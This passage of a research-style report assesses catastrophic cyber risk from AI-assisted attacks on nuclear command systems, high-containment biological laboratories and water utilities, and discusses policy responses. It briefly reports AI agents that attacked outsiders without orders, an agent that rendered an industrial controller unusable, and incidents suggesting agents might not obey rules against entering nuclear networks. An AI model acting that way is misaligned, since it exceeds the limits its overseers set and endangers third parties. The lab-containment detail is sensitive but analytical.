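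Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* objects that an AI already in control of the world would have unlimited time to kill the survivors. That may be right, but it applies only after humanity has lost control, so it has little bearing on whether an agent could break into a nuclear command system.

Both sides are arguing about a much higher threshold than catastrophe. Vermeer himself calls a nuclear war started by AI "cataclysmic". A single warhead over a large city could kill hundreds of thousands of people, so RAND's conclusion is compatible with a serious risk of catastrophe. An agent also would not need all four of Vermeer's capabilities to contribute to a smaller nuclear war. If it triggered a false warning or an alarming intrusion, frightened leaders could launch nuclear weapons in response.

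### Pledges of human control

Governments have responded mainly by promising to keep people in charge of launch decisions. In 2022 the United States committed to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain and France made a similar commitment. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

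According to the White House, the two presidents also stressed at that meeting the need to develop military AI prudently and responsibly. That principle applies beyond nuclear weapons, but it is too vague to rule out any particular use. The promise of human control covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons.

These promises make it harder for either government to justify putting AI in charge of a system like Perimetr, and they preserve the chance that someone like Petrov will doubt a warning. But Long calls such agreements the "lowest-hanging fruit". Neither side can inspect the other's software, and the 2024 statement did not include Russia, which has the largest nuclear arsenal.

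Most importantly, the promises concern only AI that a government uses itself. They do not limit outside attacks, which could still give a president false information. The 2022 American wording comes closest to addressing this because it covers the actions that inform a decision, but a person who checks a false report may still believe it.

### Putting command systems off limits

States could address the problem more directly by promising not to hack each other's nuclear command systems. Every nuclear power has an interest in its rivals not panicking, and Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer recommend developing rules of this kind. But they say a formal agreement would be difficult because nuclear and conventional forces share some systems, which makes it unclear what the promise would cover. A state might have to spare satellites that direct conventional attacks on its own troops. They also consider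 such an agreement "essentially impossible to verify".

A ban only on sabotaging nuclear command networks would leave spies free to enter them, and a victim could not tell whether an intruder also planned sabotage. A ban on all intrusions would be clearer, because any intrusion would be a violation, but governments would have to give up intelligence about the weapons they fear most. They would be tempted to cheat, and a victim would often struggle to prove who was responsible.

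Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer suggest that states could separate their nuclear systems from their conventional ones and warn adversaries that any attack on the nuclear systems would have serious consequences. Separation would make misunderstandings and violations less likely. It would also be expensive, and some states may prefer to keep the systems mixed because the risk of escalation discourages attacks on them.

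Acton thinks that governments should start with measures they can take alone, such as having military planners consider how a rival might interpret an attack on its shared systems. A state could likewise forbid its own AI agents to enter nuclear command networks, and require a senior official to approve any exception, without waiting for a treaty. This rule would reduce the risk of accidental intrusion only if the agents reliably obeyed it, and the incidents at OpenAI and AISI in July 2026 are a reason to think they might not.

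## Biological laboratories

In principle, a failure at a single laboratory could cause a catastrophe, because an organism that escapes can multiply and spread. Accidents have released dangerous organisms several times, but there is no public record of a cyberattack causing a release. Evidence about this risk therefore comes from the accidents, studies of how laboratories work, and cyberattacks that harmed laboratories in other ways.

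### How laboratories contain dangerous organisms

Laboratories work at one of four biosafety levels (BSL). According to Boston University's *Biosafety Levels*, BSL-1 suits well-understood organisms that don't consistently cause disease in healthy adults, and staff can handle them on an open bench. BSL-2 covers organisms such as salmonella, which cause illness but are a moderate hazard to trained staff. BSL-3 is for organisms that can cause serious disease when inhaled, such as the tuberculosis bacterium. BSL-4 is for the most dangerous organisms, such as the Ebola virus, which often kill and may have no treatment. The term "high-containment laboratories" usually refers to BSL-3 and BSL-4.

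Laboratory containment has several layers. Staff handle the organisms in safety cabinets, which filter the air and keep it away from the worker's face. Fans pull air into the laboratory from cleaner areas, so air tends to leak in rather than out. Fine filters clean the air before it leaves the building. Staff treat waste with heat or chemicals before it leaves, and locks and identity checks keep unauthorized people out.

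BSL-4 laboratories add another barrier between the worker and the organism. Leung, Cutts and Krishnan (2024), in *Decontamination Validation of the BSL-4 Chemical Disinfectant Deluge Shower System*, explain that some of these laboratories do all their work inside a line of sealed cabinets, while in most, staff wear full-body suits supplied with clean air under pressure. Suited workers leave through a chemical shower that disinfects the suit. Leung and colleagues tested the shower at Canada's national microbiology laboratory using pieces of suit material carrying a less dangerous virus. In three trials, five minutes of disinfectant and rinsing left no detectable live virus, a reduction of at least a million-fold.

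### Which barriers depend on computers

Most high-containment laboratories use a building automation system to control some of their containment. The system is a network of controllers and sensors much like the one that heats and cools a large office. In *Cyberbiosecurity in high-containment laboratories*, Crawford, Bobrow and colleagues (2023) say that the most advanced systems manage ventilation, air pressure, temperature and power, and may also record who enters. They point out that connecting more equipment to the system lets staff monitor the laboratory better but also increases the harm a successful intruder could do.

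Many of the other barriers don't need a network:

| Barrier | What it mainly depends on |
|---|---|
| Inward airflow | Fans, usually under building automation |
| Exhaust filters | Passive material that staff test and replace |
| Airtight walls and doors (BSL-4) | Construction and regular testing |
| Safety cabinets | Their own fans and filters; most have no internet connection |
| Protective suits | A supply of clean air, and staff who check for damage |
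| Waste treatment | Heat or chemicals, sometimes under automatic control |
| Access control | Locks, often electronic, and people |
| Safe working habits | Training and supervision |

Remote attacks on laboratories may be getting easier, because manufacturers now sell cabinets and freezers that staff can monitor remotely. But *Cyber-biological convergence*, a 2024 review, cites a report that the newest high-containment laboratories have air-gapped networks, which would make a remote attack much harder.

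How much a laboratory depends on its fans also varies with its biosafety level. BSL-3 rooms aren't normally airtight, so they rely more on inward airflow. FacilitiesNet's *Federal Publication Is a Primary Reference for Bio-Safety Standards* reports that American guidance expects a BSL-3 laboratory's airflow never to reverse, though it may stop, even if the fans or the power fail completely. A laboratory that meets this standard should maintain containment if a computer fault only stops the ventilation.

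A modern BSL-4 laboratory relies more on nearly airtight walls than on pressure differences to contain viruses. At the Robert Koch Institute, Germany's public health agency, a BSL-4 room of 60 cubic metres may leak no more than 0.45 cubic metres of air an hour. Kurth, Weber and Reichenbacher (2022), in *Maintaining differential pressure gradients does not increase safety inside modern BSL-4 laboratories*, calculated what would happen if a worker there dropped a flask containing 10 billion viruses, the most the laboratory handles in one vessel. About 2,000 would end up in the air, or 34 per cubic metre. With the ventilation running, the concentration would fall to about 14 per cubic metre after five minutes and to less than one after twenty. Someone who walked into the next room after five minutes would carry about 11 viruses with them, whether or not the two rooms were at different pressures.

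Kurth and colleagues conclude that pressure differences between airtight rooms add no safety, provided the rooms stay sealed and the laboratory keeps exchanging its air. If so, a fault that upset only those pressures would be less dangerous than it sounds, especially since anyone in the next room would also be wearing a suit. But Kurth and colleagues did not test their conclusion with an actual spill, and they say the hazard could change for a laboratory that processed large quantities of virus or kept large animals.

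### From a failed barrier to an outbreak

A computer fault would lead to an outbreak only if several other things also went wrong. The fault would have to disable a barrier that no other safeguard backed up. A live organism would have to be exposed at that moment and escape in large enough quantities to infect someone. The infection would then have to spread before doctors recognised it. Laboratory organisms are kept in closed containers inside freezers or cabinets most of the time, so a ventilation failure at night might release nothing.

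Past accidents show that the whole sequence can happen without a hacker. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a Soviet military plant in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg. According to *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* (2026), workers had removed a clogged exhaust filter without replacing it, and the machines ran as usual for several hours. Officials blamed contaminated meat. Soviet reports listed 96 cases and 66 deaths, but other estimates range from about 105 deaths to a thousand. Nobody can settle the death toll because the KGB reportedly destroyed most of the hospital records.

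Sverdlovsk was a production plant, so far more of the organism could escape than in the German calculation. Anthrax very rarely spreads between people, so the deaths stopped once those who had inhaled it had recovered or died. On the severity scale used earlier, the accident was at most a regional emergency.

In 2007 foot-and-mouth disease, which affects cattle and other farm animals but very rarely people, broke out on farms near Pirbright in southern England. Two organisations there, a government-funded institute and a vaccine company, were working with the virus. Investigators concluded that the virus had probably leaked from old, damaged drains that carried waste to its final treatment, and that vehicles had then taken contaminated soil off the site. The disease reached eight farms. The drains had needed repair for years, but the organisations involved had not agreed on who should pay.

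Neither accident involved a malfunctioning control system. A missing filter led to one and a cracked pipe to the other, because nobody noticed or fixed them in time. A laboratory that neglects its maintenance may therefore be at greater risk from that neglect than from hackers, and it would have fewer intact containment barriers if a hacker did get in.

A contagious organism would be more dangerous than anthrax, but it would not be certain to cause an outbreak. During the 2003 SARS epidemic, each patient infected about three others on average before health authorities intervened, yet most patients infected nobody. In a standard model of this uneven spread, the chance *q* that a single case fails to start a lasting outbreak satisfies q = (1 + (3/0.16)(1 − q))<sup>−0.16</sup>, where 0.16 measures how unevenly infections are distributed among patients. The solution is about 76%. If five people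 independently carried the infection out of the laboratory, the chance of at least one lasting outbreak would be 1 − 0.76<sup>5</sup>, or about 75%.

Quick detection improves these odds. In 2004 two researchers caught SARS at a virus institute in Beijing, and the infection spread to seven other people, one of whom died. Authorities traced and quarantined hundreds of contacts, and the outbreak ended. The influenza that spread around the world in 1977 is a more worrying precedent. It closely resembled a strain from the 1950s, and many scientists suspect that it came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial. By one estimate, it killed about 700,000 people, which would meet Posner's standard for a catastrophe. Nobody has established how it began, but a laboratory accident on that scale is at least plausible.

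### What researchers have studied

Cyberbiosecurity, the study of computer security in biology, is a young field. Murch, So and colleagues (2018), in *Cyberbiosecurity*, proposed it as a discipline that would bring together experts in biological and computer security, who mostly didn't know each other's work. They drew partly on a detailed study of one plant that makes drugs for clinical trials. They found possible weaknesses throughout the plant, from its suppliers to its computers, including some that an attacker could exploit only in person. They thought fairly simple measures could often reduce the risk considerably.

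Murch and colleagues examined the plant without interfering with anything. Their study is good evidence that such a plant can have weaknesses its owners haven't noticed, but it doesn't show what would happen if someone exploited them. They published only the general findings, so outsiders can't judge how serious the weaknesses were.

In *Cyberbiosecurity Implications for the Laboratory of the Future*, Reed and Dunaway (2019) warn that tampering with building controls could expose staff or release organisms. They also call cyber intrusions an "existential threat" to life-science organisations, mostly meaning ruined finances and reputations. The paper is expert opinion and contains no experiment or estimate of likelihood. Reed and Dunaway say they know of no cyber intrusion that had destroyed organisms or disrupted equipment in this way at an American laboratory holding the most tightly regulated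 organisms.

Crawford and colleagues were more systematic, listing the connected equipment in a typical high-containment laboratory and working out what might happen if each item failed or gave false information. They found that the consequences could include infected workers and the spread of disease outside the laboratory. But their method does not estimate how often such failures would occur, and they did not test whether the other barriers would hold. They also left out laboratories that work with live animals, where some of the containment problems are hardest.

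Few surveys show how well laboratories protect themselves in practice. *Evaluating laboratory cyberbiosecurity capacity in Morocco* (2026) describes a self-assessment tool and its first trial in that country. Self-assessment is an inexpensive way to find laboratories that have no security plan, but it is poorly suited to testing whether a plan works, since staff may not know what they have missed.

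In the best-known demonstration, in 2017, researchers at the University of Washington stored malicious code in a strand of DNA and used it to take over a computer that processed the DNA's sequence. They had first weakened the software themselves, but Reed and Dunaway defend the experiment because the same team also found poor security in programs that real laboratories use. That finding matters more. Still, a hacked sequencing computer threatens a laboratory's data and perhaps its office network, not containment systems such as air filters.

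In 2021, hackers broke into equipment at a structural biology laboratory at the University of Oxford and, according to Crawford and colleagues, demonstrated that they could control pumps and pressure. This was not a high-containment laboratory, and no organism escaped, but the attack is better evidence than any of the desk studies that intruders can reach laboratory machinery.

None of these works reports a containment failure caused by a cyberattack. Victims keep many intrusions secret, so there could have been some that staff caught before anything escaped. A large release would be harder to hide, as the Soviet authorities found. None of the tests of AI agents described earlier involved a laboratory's containment. The American warning of August 2026 about AI-written attack scripts listed commercial buildings among the main targets but did not mention laboratories, which use similar building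 controls.

### Tardigrade and ransomware

In November 2021 BIO-ISAC, an industry group that shares warnings about cyberattacks among biology companies, announced that it had found unusually advanced malware, which it named Tardigrade, at two biomanufacturing sites. The group claimed that Tardigrade could change its own form to avoid detection and keep spreading through a network after losing contact with its operators (Threatpost, 2021). If so, it was an early example of the independence that people now fear from AI agents, though nobody claimed that it used a language model.

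Other security researchers doubted the claims. They said the file BIO-ISAC's analysts had examined was a well-known commercial hacking tool, unrelated to the older malware family BIO-ISAC had named. Charles Fracchia, whose company BioBright had done the analysis, replied that two outside parties had confirmed its findings. But he did not name them at the time, and he put only "maybe a 65 percent confidence level" on the program's link to the older family. BioBright works in biomedical cybersecurity, so it had a commercial interest in the discovery.

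Both sides could agree that somebody had broken into the two sites, but they disputed how sophisticated the attackers were. Threatpost found no direct evidence that the attackers were after vaccines in particular. Nobody reported a release or any damage to production. The case is therefore weak evidence about autonomous attacks and no evidence about containment.

The attacks that have done the most harm to laboratories and drug makers were cruder. The NotPetya worm of 2017 was not aimed specifically at Merck, but it stopped the pharmaceutical company's production of several drugs and vaccines. Reed and Dunaway report that Merck had to borrow $240 million worth of human papillomavirus vaccine from an American government stockpile. The stockpile and other manufacturers met the demand, so patients did not go without. In October 2020 another cyberattack led Dr. Reddy's, an Indian contractor for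 Russia's COVID-19 vaccine, to close plants.

Hospitals depend on laboratories for quick results, and delays can be fatal. In June 2024 ransomware disabled the computers of Synnovis, which analyses blood samples for several London hospitals. The hospitals postponed more than 10,000 appointments as a result. A year later, one of the hospital trusts said that a long wait for a blood test had contributed to a patient's death.

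Also in June 2024, ransomware struck South Africa's National Health Laboratory Service and delayed test results across the country during an mpox outbreak. The service includes the institute that runs South Africa's BSL-4 laboratory, but no public report describes any effect on the laboratory's containment. The case shows that a serious attack on the organisation that runs such a laboratory need not release pathogens, though one case can't establish that office networks and containment systems are always separate.

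These attacks also suggest a less direct way for hackers to worsen an epidemic. If the laboratories that identify a disease stop working, doctors will recognise cases later and more people will catch it. Hackers could do this without controlling ventilation or filters, and ordinary criminals have already caused this kind of disruption by accident. Such an attack would do the most damage during an outbreak that had begun for some other reason.

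### Stolen data, automated laboratories and DNA orders

Hackers could also help someone make or obtain a dangerous organism without causing any barrier to fail. Crawford and colleagues found few ways a cyberattack could lead to the theft of organisms, but several ways it could lead to the theft of research data. They note that a laboratory protects its data entirely through computers, so an intruder who gets past them faces no physical barrier. A thief would still need skill, materials and somewhere to work. Stolen data would help a capable group most and a group with no biological training least.

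Automated laboratories could reduce the need to have a laboratory of one's own. In a cloud laboratory, customers send instructions over the internet and robots carry out the experiment, perhaps on another continent. In *Automated Laboratory Security Tiers*, Smith, Hanke and colleagues (2026) are concerned that the most automated cloud laboratories combine remote operation with limited human oversight, and that existing safety rules don't adequately address this. They propose sorting such laboratories into security tiers.

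This seems a sensible response because the danger depends heavily on what a laboratory's equipment can do. A customer with a valid account, or an AI agent acting for one, might request harmful work without hacking anything. A person reviewing each request might catch harmful work that a robot would miss. However, commercial cloud laboratories mostly work at the lower biosafety levels and don't keep the organisms held in high-containment laboratories.

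Many companies that make DNA to order check customers' identities and compare orders against lists of dangerous sequences. *A national framework for managing dual-use research of concern* (2026), which deals with research that people could misuse to cause harm, lists ordering platforms among the systems that governments should protect from tampering. None of the works discussed here describes hackers obtaining dangerous DNA by tampering with an ordering platform. As with data theft, anyone who did so would still have most of the difficult biology left to do.

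### Security rules and their gaps

The United States keeps a list of especially dangerous organisms and toxins, called select agents. Any laboratory that holds them must register with the government and have a security plan that covers information security. Among other things, the laboratory must limit outside connections to the systems that manage its security, give staff access only to what they need, guard against malicious software, install updates and have a backup in case its electronic access controls stop working.

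These rules are binding but mainly concern keeping people and malicious software away from the organisms and the records. They cover the computers that control airflow in much less detail. A laboratory could have well-protected door locks and still run its ventilation on an old system shared with the rest of a university. Crawford and colleagues warn that an intrusion anywhere in a university could affect its laboratories if their systems are connected.

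Guidance on safe working practice covers more laboratories but has less force. The main American manual, CDC's *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition*, is advisory and "not intended to be a regulatory document". Crawford and colleagues found that neither this manual nor the World Health Organization's equivalent explicitly included cyber risks. The World Health Organization has since partly filled this gap by discussing cybersecurity in its separate guidance on laboratory biosecurity, which it updated in 2024.

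Reporting is another weakness. According to Reed and Dunaway, American laboratories had to tell the select agent programme about the theft, loss or release of a listed organism, or a person's exposure to it. They did not have to report an intrusion that destroyed organisms without releasing any. Reed and Dunaway knew of no requirement for BSL-2 laboratories, or BSL-3 laboratories without select agents, to report such events. Regulators would therefore probably hear about a serious release but might never learn of the near misses that could have warned them.

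Secrecy makes this worse. The law exempts some of the programme's information from public records requests. This keeps it from attackers, but Reed and Dunaway complain that it also keeps it from companies that could fix the problems. A confidential system for sharing reports among laboratories would avoid much of this conflict, and the 2026 framework on dual-use research recommends something similar. It also calls on governments to require cyber risk assessments at laboratories that handle high-consequence materials, and to set minimum standards based on each laboratory's type and risk.

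Much of that advice comes from Crawford and colleagues, so the two works are not independent evidence that the danger is large. Required assessments would be worth having even if the danger turned out to be small, because nobody outside government knows how many high-containment laboratories have ventilation controls that an intruder could reach from the internet. The assessments would begin to answer that question.

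## Whether many breaches would add up to a large-scale crisis

Hackers who attacked American water systems in July 2026 breached hundreds of facilities, but most of the breaches caused little or no visible disruption. Some former officials nevertheless told Axios that a series of smaller attacks could be as dangerous as one big one. The danger depends largely on whether the failures happen at the same time and whether each one makes the others harder to repair.

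### A thousand utilities

Suppose that 1,000 utilities each have a 1% chance of a serious failure in any year. If the causes are independent, about ten will fail each year. If the utilities instead all use the same product, and there is a 1% chance each year that someone exploits a flaw in it and stops them all, each utility's risk is still 1% and the average is still ten failures a year. But all 1,000 could now fail at once, which would be extremely unlikely if the causes were independent.

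| | Independent causes | One shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Average failures per year | 10 | 10 |
| Most years | 4 to 17 failures | No failures |
| Chance of 25 or more in a year | Less than 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Worst year in a typical century | About 18 failures | 1,000 failures |

A shared flaw is also easy to overlook. If it had a 1% chance of causing a failure each year, there would be a 90% chance (0.99<sup>10</sup>) of ten years without one, and the utilities might take that as evidence that they were safe.

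Limited repair capacity makes the difference larger. Suppose specialists can restore 20 utilities a week. If ten failed on the same day, the average wait would be about a quarter of a week, and the utilities would lose 2.5 weeks of service in total. If all 1,000 failed, the average wait would be 25 weeks and the total would be 25,000 weeks. A hundred times as many failures would cause 10,000 times as much lost service, so the average harm differs between the two cases even though the average number of failures is the same.

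Real utilities fall between these extremes. They don't all use the same equipment, but a few manufacturers dominate the market, and contractors had set up several of the July victims' networks in similar ways. Many utilities could also run by hand while they waited, though few could do so for 25 weeks.

### NotPetya and CrowdStrike

NotPetya, the worm of June 2017, is the best example of an attack that spread through a shared supplier. It began in Ukraine with a widely used accounting program and reached companies around the world. The American and British governments blamed the Russian military. BlueDot, an organisation that runs courses on AI safety, writes that the worm brought the shipping company Maersk to a halt for a week.

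Maersk kept shipping while it recovered from the NotPetya cyberattack. Its chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, said in January 2018 that the company had rebuilt 4,000 servers and 45,000 computers in ten days, and that shipping volume had fallen by only 20% during that time because staff did the work by hand. Manual work was therefore enough to keep even a huge global company running for about ten days. NotPetya also damaged many companies in different industries at once, but there are no confirmed deaths from it.

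The CrowdStrike failure of July 2024 spread faster and involved no attacker. CrowdStrike, a security company, sent its customers a faulty update that crashed their Windows computers. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by then about 8.5 million machines had failed, according to Microsoft. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations. Staff had to repair many of the computers one at a time. Parametrix, a cyber insurance company, estimated that the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion.

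Those 8.5 million machines were less than 1% of all Windows computers, so a product on a small share of machines can cause widespread disruption if airlines and hospitals depend on it. But most customers recovered within days because CrowdStrike knew what had gone wrong and told them how to fix it. An attacker would have no reason to help and might break the machines again.

### The outages of November 2026

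The government and the companies affected said there was no evidence of a cyberattack behind a series of American outages in November 2026, although the outages looked to many people like a coordinated attack. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Microsoft's email and office services failed on 11 November. On 13 November a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded flights nationwide for more than four hours. United Airlines and JPMorgan Chase had trouble on 16 November, as did Apple, Marriott and the NSA the next day.

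Hurried patching probably explains some of these failures. In October, researchers using AI found serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites run on. Global Rift's *"Black October" Shows How AI Is Changing the Economics of Hacking* (2026) reports that attackers moved to exploit them within hours, so organisations had to install fixes quickly. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said some NSA systems did "not come back up" after this patching. Bank of America's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, gave a similar explanation (Betz, *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages*, 2026). A congressional official said organisations were pushing through more patches at once "than the system was designed for" (Tangermann, *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI*, 2026).

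This explanation doesn't fit the whole cluster. The FAA blamed a copper wire it was replacing with fibre-optic cable. Microsoft traced its failure partly to a defective network fix it had begun installing in the summer, before the PHP alert. Mathis (2026), in *Are AI-driven outages the new normal?*, quotes the journalist John Herrman's view that the cluster was probably a "lumpy coincidence". Media attention may also have made the cluster look larger, since a sign-in problem on Marriott's website would not normally make national news alongside grounded aircraft.

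Still, the NSA and the banks may have shared a cause without sharing a flaw or an attacker. They were all rushing to fix their systems, which made them more likely to break something. AI could increase the chance of simultaneous failures in this way even if it never helped an attacker. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance, an American non-profit, compares these rushed fixes to closing a cracked bridge for repairs, which is disruptive but better than letting it collapse. *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026) also quotes him as saying that staff don't always have time to test every update fully. This creates a dilemma for a water plant, because a bad update could stop the same pumps that an attacker would.

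### Dependence and overwhelmed repair crews

Failures can also spread between industries that share no software. A winter storm in February 2021 cut off electricity to millions of Texans. Some of the equipment that supplied gas to power stations ran on electricity, so the blackouts reduced the stations' fuel supply. Water plants lost power and pipes froze. In *The Winter Storm of 2021*, a University of Houston survey, 49% of Texans said they had lost running water, for an average of 52 hours. The state counted 246 deaths. The storm was a regional emergency on the severity scale used earlier, and it is better evidence of what a long blackout can do than any cyberattack so far.

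How long such an emergency lasts depends on who can make repairs. The News International's *Cyber firms turn away hack victims as AI-powered attacks surge* (2026) summarises a Reuters survey of 16 security companies after a wave of attacks in October 2026. The Israeli firm Sygnia reached capacity on 29 October and turned away as many victims that day as in the first half of the year. Kroll had 72% more incidents than a year earlier, and Rapid7 had 41% more.

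The evidence is more mixed than the headline suggests. Sophos and Huntress saw no overall increase. Rapid7 had more cases, but most of the extra ones were minor, and the number of severe breaches held steady. Sygnia's comparison also omits the number of victims it turned away, which could have been very small. But if some responders were already at capacity during a wave of mostly ordinary intrusions, they would have little room for a national emergency.

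Large companies can also outbid small organizations for help. Forlini reports that Bank of America hired 1,000 contractors, in addition to 3,000 of its own staff, to fix flaws found by Anthropic's Mythos model. A town with two water operators can't compete for workers on that scale. People who can rebuild industrial controls are probably even scarcer, and the survey doesn't show how many are available.

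### Panic and retaliation

The public's reaction can turn a limited failure into a shortage. In May 2021 criminals locked the office computers of Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to much of the eastern United States. The company shut the pipeline down for several days as a precaution. Worried drivers added to the shortage by rushing to fill their tanks, and thousands of petrol stations ran dry.

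The November outages caused milder alarm. Ma (2026), in *Even FEMA officials are worried about the string of outages*, reports that more shoppers stocked up on emergency supplies at Costco and Walmart. Two officials at FEMA, the federal emergency agency, doubted that the outages were a coincidence, and one withdrew extra cash. This happened even though officials repeatedly denied that there had been an attack. Nobody reported shortages of food or money, so the episode is weak evidence that panic would make a crisis much worse. But it suggests that people may not believe an accurate explanation when one outage follows another.

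A government might also misread events. Paul Nakasone, the former NSA director, told Axios that the United States would respond to an attack and "not necessarily only in cyberspace". Retaliation is one of the few ways a modest cyberattack could lead to mass deaths, especially if a nuclear power mistook an intrusion for preparation for war. In November, officials had several days to investigate, and no obvious confrontation was forcing them to decide sooner. With less time, they might have blamed a rival for what turned out to be the replacement of a wire.

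### An insurer's blackout

*Business Blackout* (2015), a report by the insurance market Lloyd's of London and the University of Cambridge, combines several of these problems in one scenario. Hackers damage 50 generators in the northeastern United States, and 93 million people in 15 states lose power. Some get it back within a day, while others wait weeks. Electric water pumps stop, ports close and more people die as safety systems fail. The American economy loses $243 billion, or more than $1 trillion in the most severe version.

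The figures in the Lloyd's scenario depend on the attackers physically damaging many generators at nearly the same time. Large generators take a long time to replace, so the outage lasts. The 2015 and 2016 attacks on Ukraine's grid only switched the power off, and engineers restored it within hours. If hackers did no more than that in the Lloyd's scenario, most of the loss would disappear. The scenario usefully estimates what would follow a successful attack, but it is poor evidence that anyone could carry one out.

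Insurers worry about widespread cyberattacks because many customers would claim at once. Hinton (2026), in *Swiss Re*, reports on a study by the reinsurer's research institute and the London School of Economics, which defines "extreme cyber accumulation" as too large for private companies to bear. Hinton does not estimate how likely it is, and Swiss Re would benefit if governments took on some of the risk. According to Sellers (2026), in *G7 to war-game AI cyberattacks on banks as regulators sound systemic alarm*, G7 finance ministers approved exercises on AI attacks in October.

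### Whether AI agents make failures more alike

AI agents could make failures more alike by finding flaws in widely used software. Lake (2026), in *‘The assertion that the AI is an autonomous being is insane’*, describes one of October's PHP flaws as a decade old. Once it was found, many websites had to fix it at once. Attackers who use the same few models may also tend to find the same flaws. Koch expects most criminals to use packaged services built by others rather than discover new flaws themselves, which would make their attacks more similar.

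Attackers' speed has a similar effect. Suppose that half of the 1,000 utilities install a fix for a flaw within 30 days, and half of the rest in the next 30. Attackers who need 30 days to exploit the flaw will find 500 utilities still exposed, while those who need only one day will find about 977.

Agents can also tailor an attack to each site, which might make the failures less alike. One utility might lose its pumps, another might lose its billing records, and a third might stop the intruder. If an agent had an independent 30% chance of success at each of 1,000 sites, about 300 sites would fail, and the chance of all 1,000 failing would be practically zero. However, different failures might be harder to repair because one fix would not work everywhere.

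But 300 is far more than ten, and tailoring removes some of the protection that utilities get from using different equipment. If one group launches all the attacks on the same day, the failures will still happen together. AI agents therefore probably make simultaneous failures more likely overall. The October wave demonstrated common flaws and faster attacks, but researchers have seen tailored attacks on industrial sites mostly in laboratories, so the evidence for those is weaker.

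### The case against a cyber catastrophe

The political scientist Thomas Rid argues in *Cyber War Will Not Take Place* (2013) that an act of war must be potentially violent, political and a means of forcing an opponent to do something. He found no cyberattack that met all three conditions, and classed the known ones as sabotage, espionage or subversion. Lindsay's *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (2013) suggests that the damage has stayed limited because only powerful states have the resources to sabotage a well-protected plant, and they often choose hacking because they want to avoid a war. The Stuxnet attack itself only delayed Iran's nuclear programme.

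Lennart Maschmeyer argues in *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021) that attackers must trade off speed, intensity and control. An attacker who hurries has less time to learn how the target works, so the attack is likely to be weaker or less predictable. Causing more damage takes more preparation and carries more risk of discovery or unintended effects. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), expect AI to change the world over decades, as electricity did, because organisations are slow to adopt new technology even when it works. They also expect AI that finds security flaws to help defenders.

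Together these arguments make a strong case, and it fits the historical record. Hackers have attacked industrial equipment for more than 25 years, with no confirmed mass-casualty attack.

Rid's claim still held in 2026, since no known cyberattack that year killed large numbers of people. But he was writing about war, and a catastrophe need not be a war. An agent that caused mass deaths by accident, for example, would have no political purpose.

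Lindsay's premise that serious attacks need a state's resources has weakened, because agents have since solved Zero Energy cheaply and moved equipment in Booz Allen's laboratory. But neither test involved lasting damage at a working plant, so the premise still stands for attacks of that kind. Deterrence also still works on states, although it can't restrain an agent that acts without orders.

The results also weaken part of Maschmeyer's trade-off, since GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy much faster than its predecessor and just as reliably. But control remains a problem. Claude left Forescout's industrial controller unusable, and other agents attacked outsiders without orders. Poor control will discourage an attacker who wants a precise result, but not one who doesn't care about precision. NotPetya did most of its damage far from Ukraine.

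Narayanan and Kapoor's main premise, that AI is adopted slowly, fits utilities much better than attackers. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public register, lists 80 reported attacks in 2025 in which attackers used or probably used AI, and 177 in 2026 up to 17 November. AI ran the whole attack in only 25 of the 289 cases since 2023. The register counts published reports, so some of the increase may come from greater interest in the subject. If criminals adopt AI in months while water plants take years, the plants' slow adoption will make the danger worse.

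Narayanan and Kapoor are still right that a technical ability doesn't immediately produce an equal amount of harm. In Rapid7's data, severe breaches did not increase along with minor ones. Criminals can also handle only so many victims at once. When one of Sygnia's clients tried to pay a ransom in October, the gang replied that it was "too busy currently" and asked the company to wait.

### Attack and defence as both improve

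AI that finds software flaws helps both attackers and defenders, so the outcome depends on how the balance between them changes as both improve. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argue that when both sides invest more, attackers may gain at first and defenders later. They call this offensive-then-defensive scaling, and finding software flaws is one of their examples.

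As a simplified example, suppose a program has ten flaws, and attackers and defenders each have the same independent chance *p* of finding any one of them. Attackers can use a flaw if they find it and defenders don't. The chance that attackers have at least one usable flaw is 1 − (1 − p(1 − p))<sup>10</sup>. The last column of the table shows this chance if users install only half of the fixes, at random.

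| Chance that each side finds a flaw | Attackers have a usable flaw, all fixes installed | Attackers have a usable flaw, half installed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 61% | 63% |
| 50% | 94% | 99% |
| 90% | 61% | More than 99% |
| 99% | 9% | More than 99% |

If users install every fix, the danger rises and then falls, because defenders eventually find nearly every flaw. Steinhauer similarly expects the discovery of flaws to peak and then decline. The surge of fixes in 2026 suggests that software makers are somewhere on this curve, but nobody knows how close they are to the peak. New software also brings new flaws, which could delay or prevent the decline. Justin Cappos, a computer scientist at New York University, told Grantham-Philips and colleagues that AI is still better at exploiting flaws than at fixing them.

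The last column better describes many water plants and other industrial sites, which may wait months to install an update or never install it. When attackers and defenders both get better at finding flaws, attackers have more flaws to use against these sites, and the sites get little relief later. A large software company could end this period safer while the utilities that run its older products become easier to attack.

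## Protecting the facilities

Water plant operators who can't install updates promptly can still make software flaws harder to reach and limit what an intruder can do with them. They use layers of defense that interrupt different steps of an attack.

| Layer | What it interrupts | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing what equipment exists | Nothing by itself, but the other layers depend on it | Staff time, again after every change |
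| Removing equipment from the public internet | Direct access to the controls | Long drives to remote sites |
| Access controls | Gaining a foothold and spreading with stolen logins | Little money, but slower access in an emergency |
| Segmentation and one-way links | Moving from the office network to the OT | New equipment, specialist work and planned outages |
| Monitoring | An attack already under way | Someone to answer alerts day and night |
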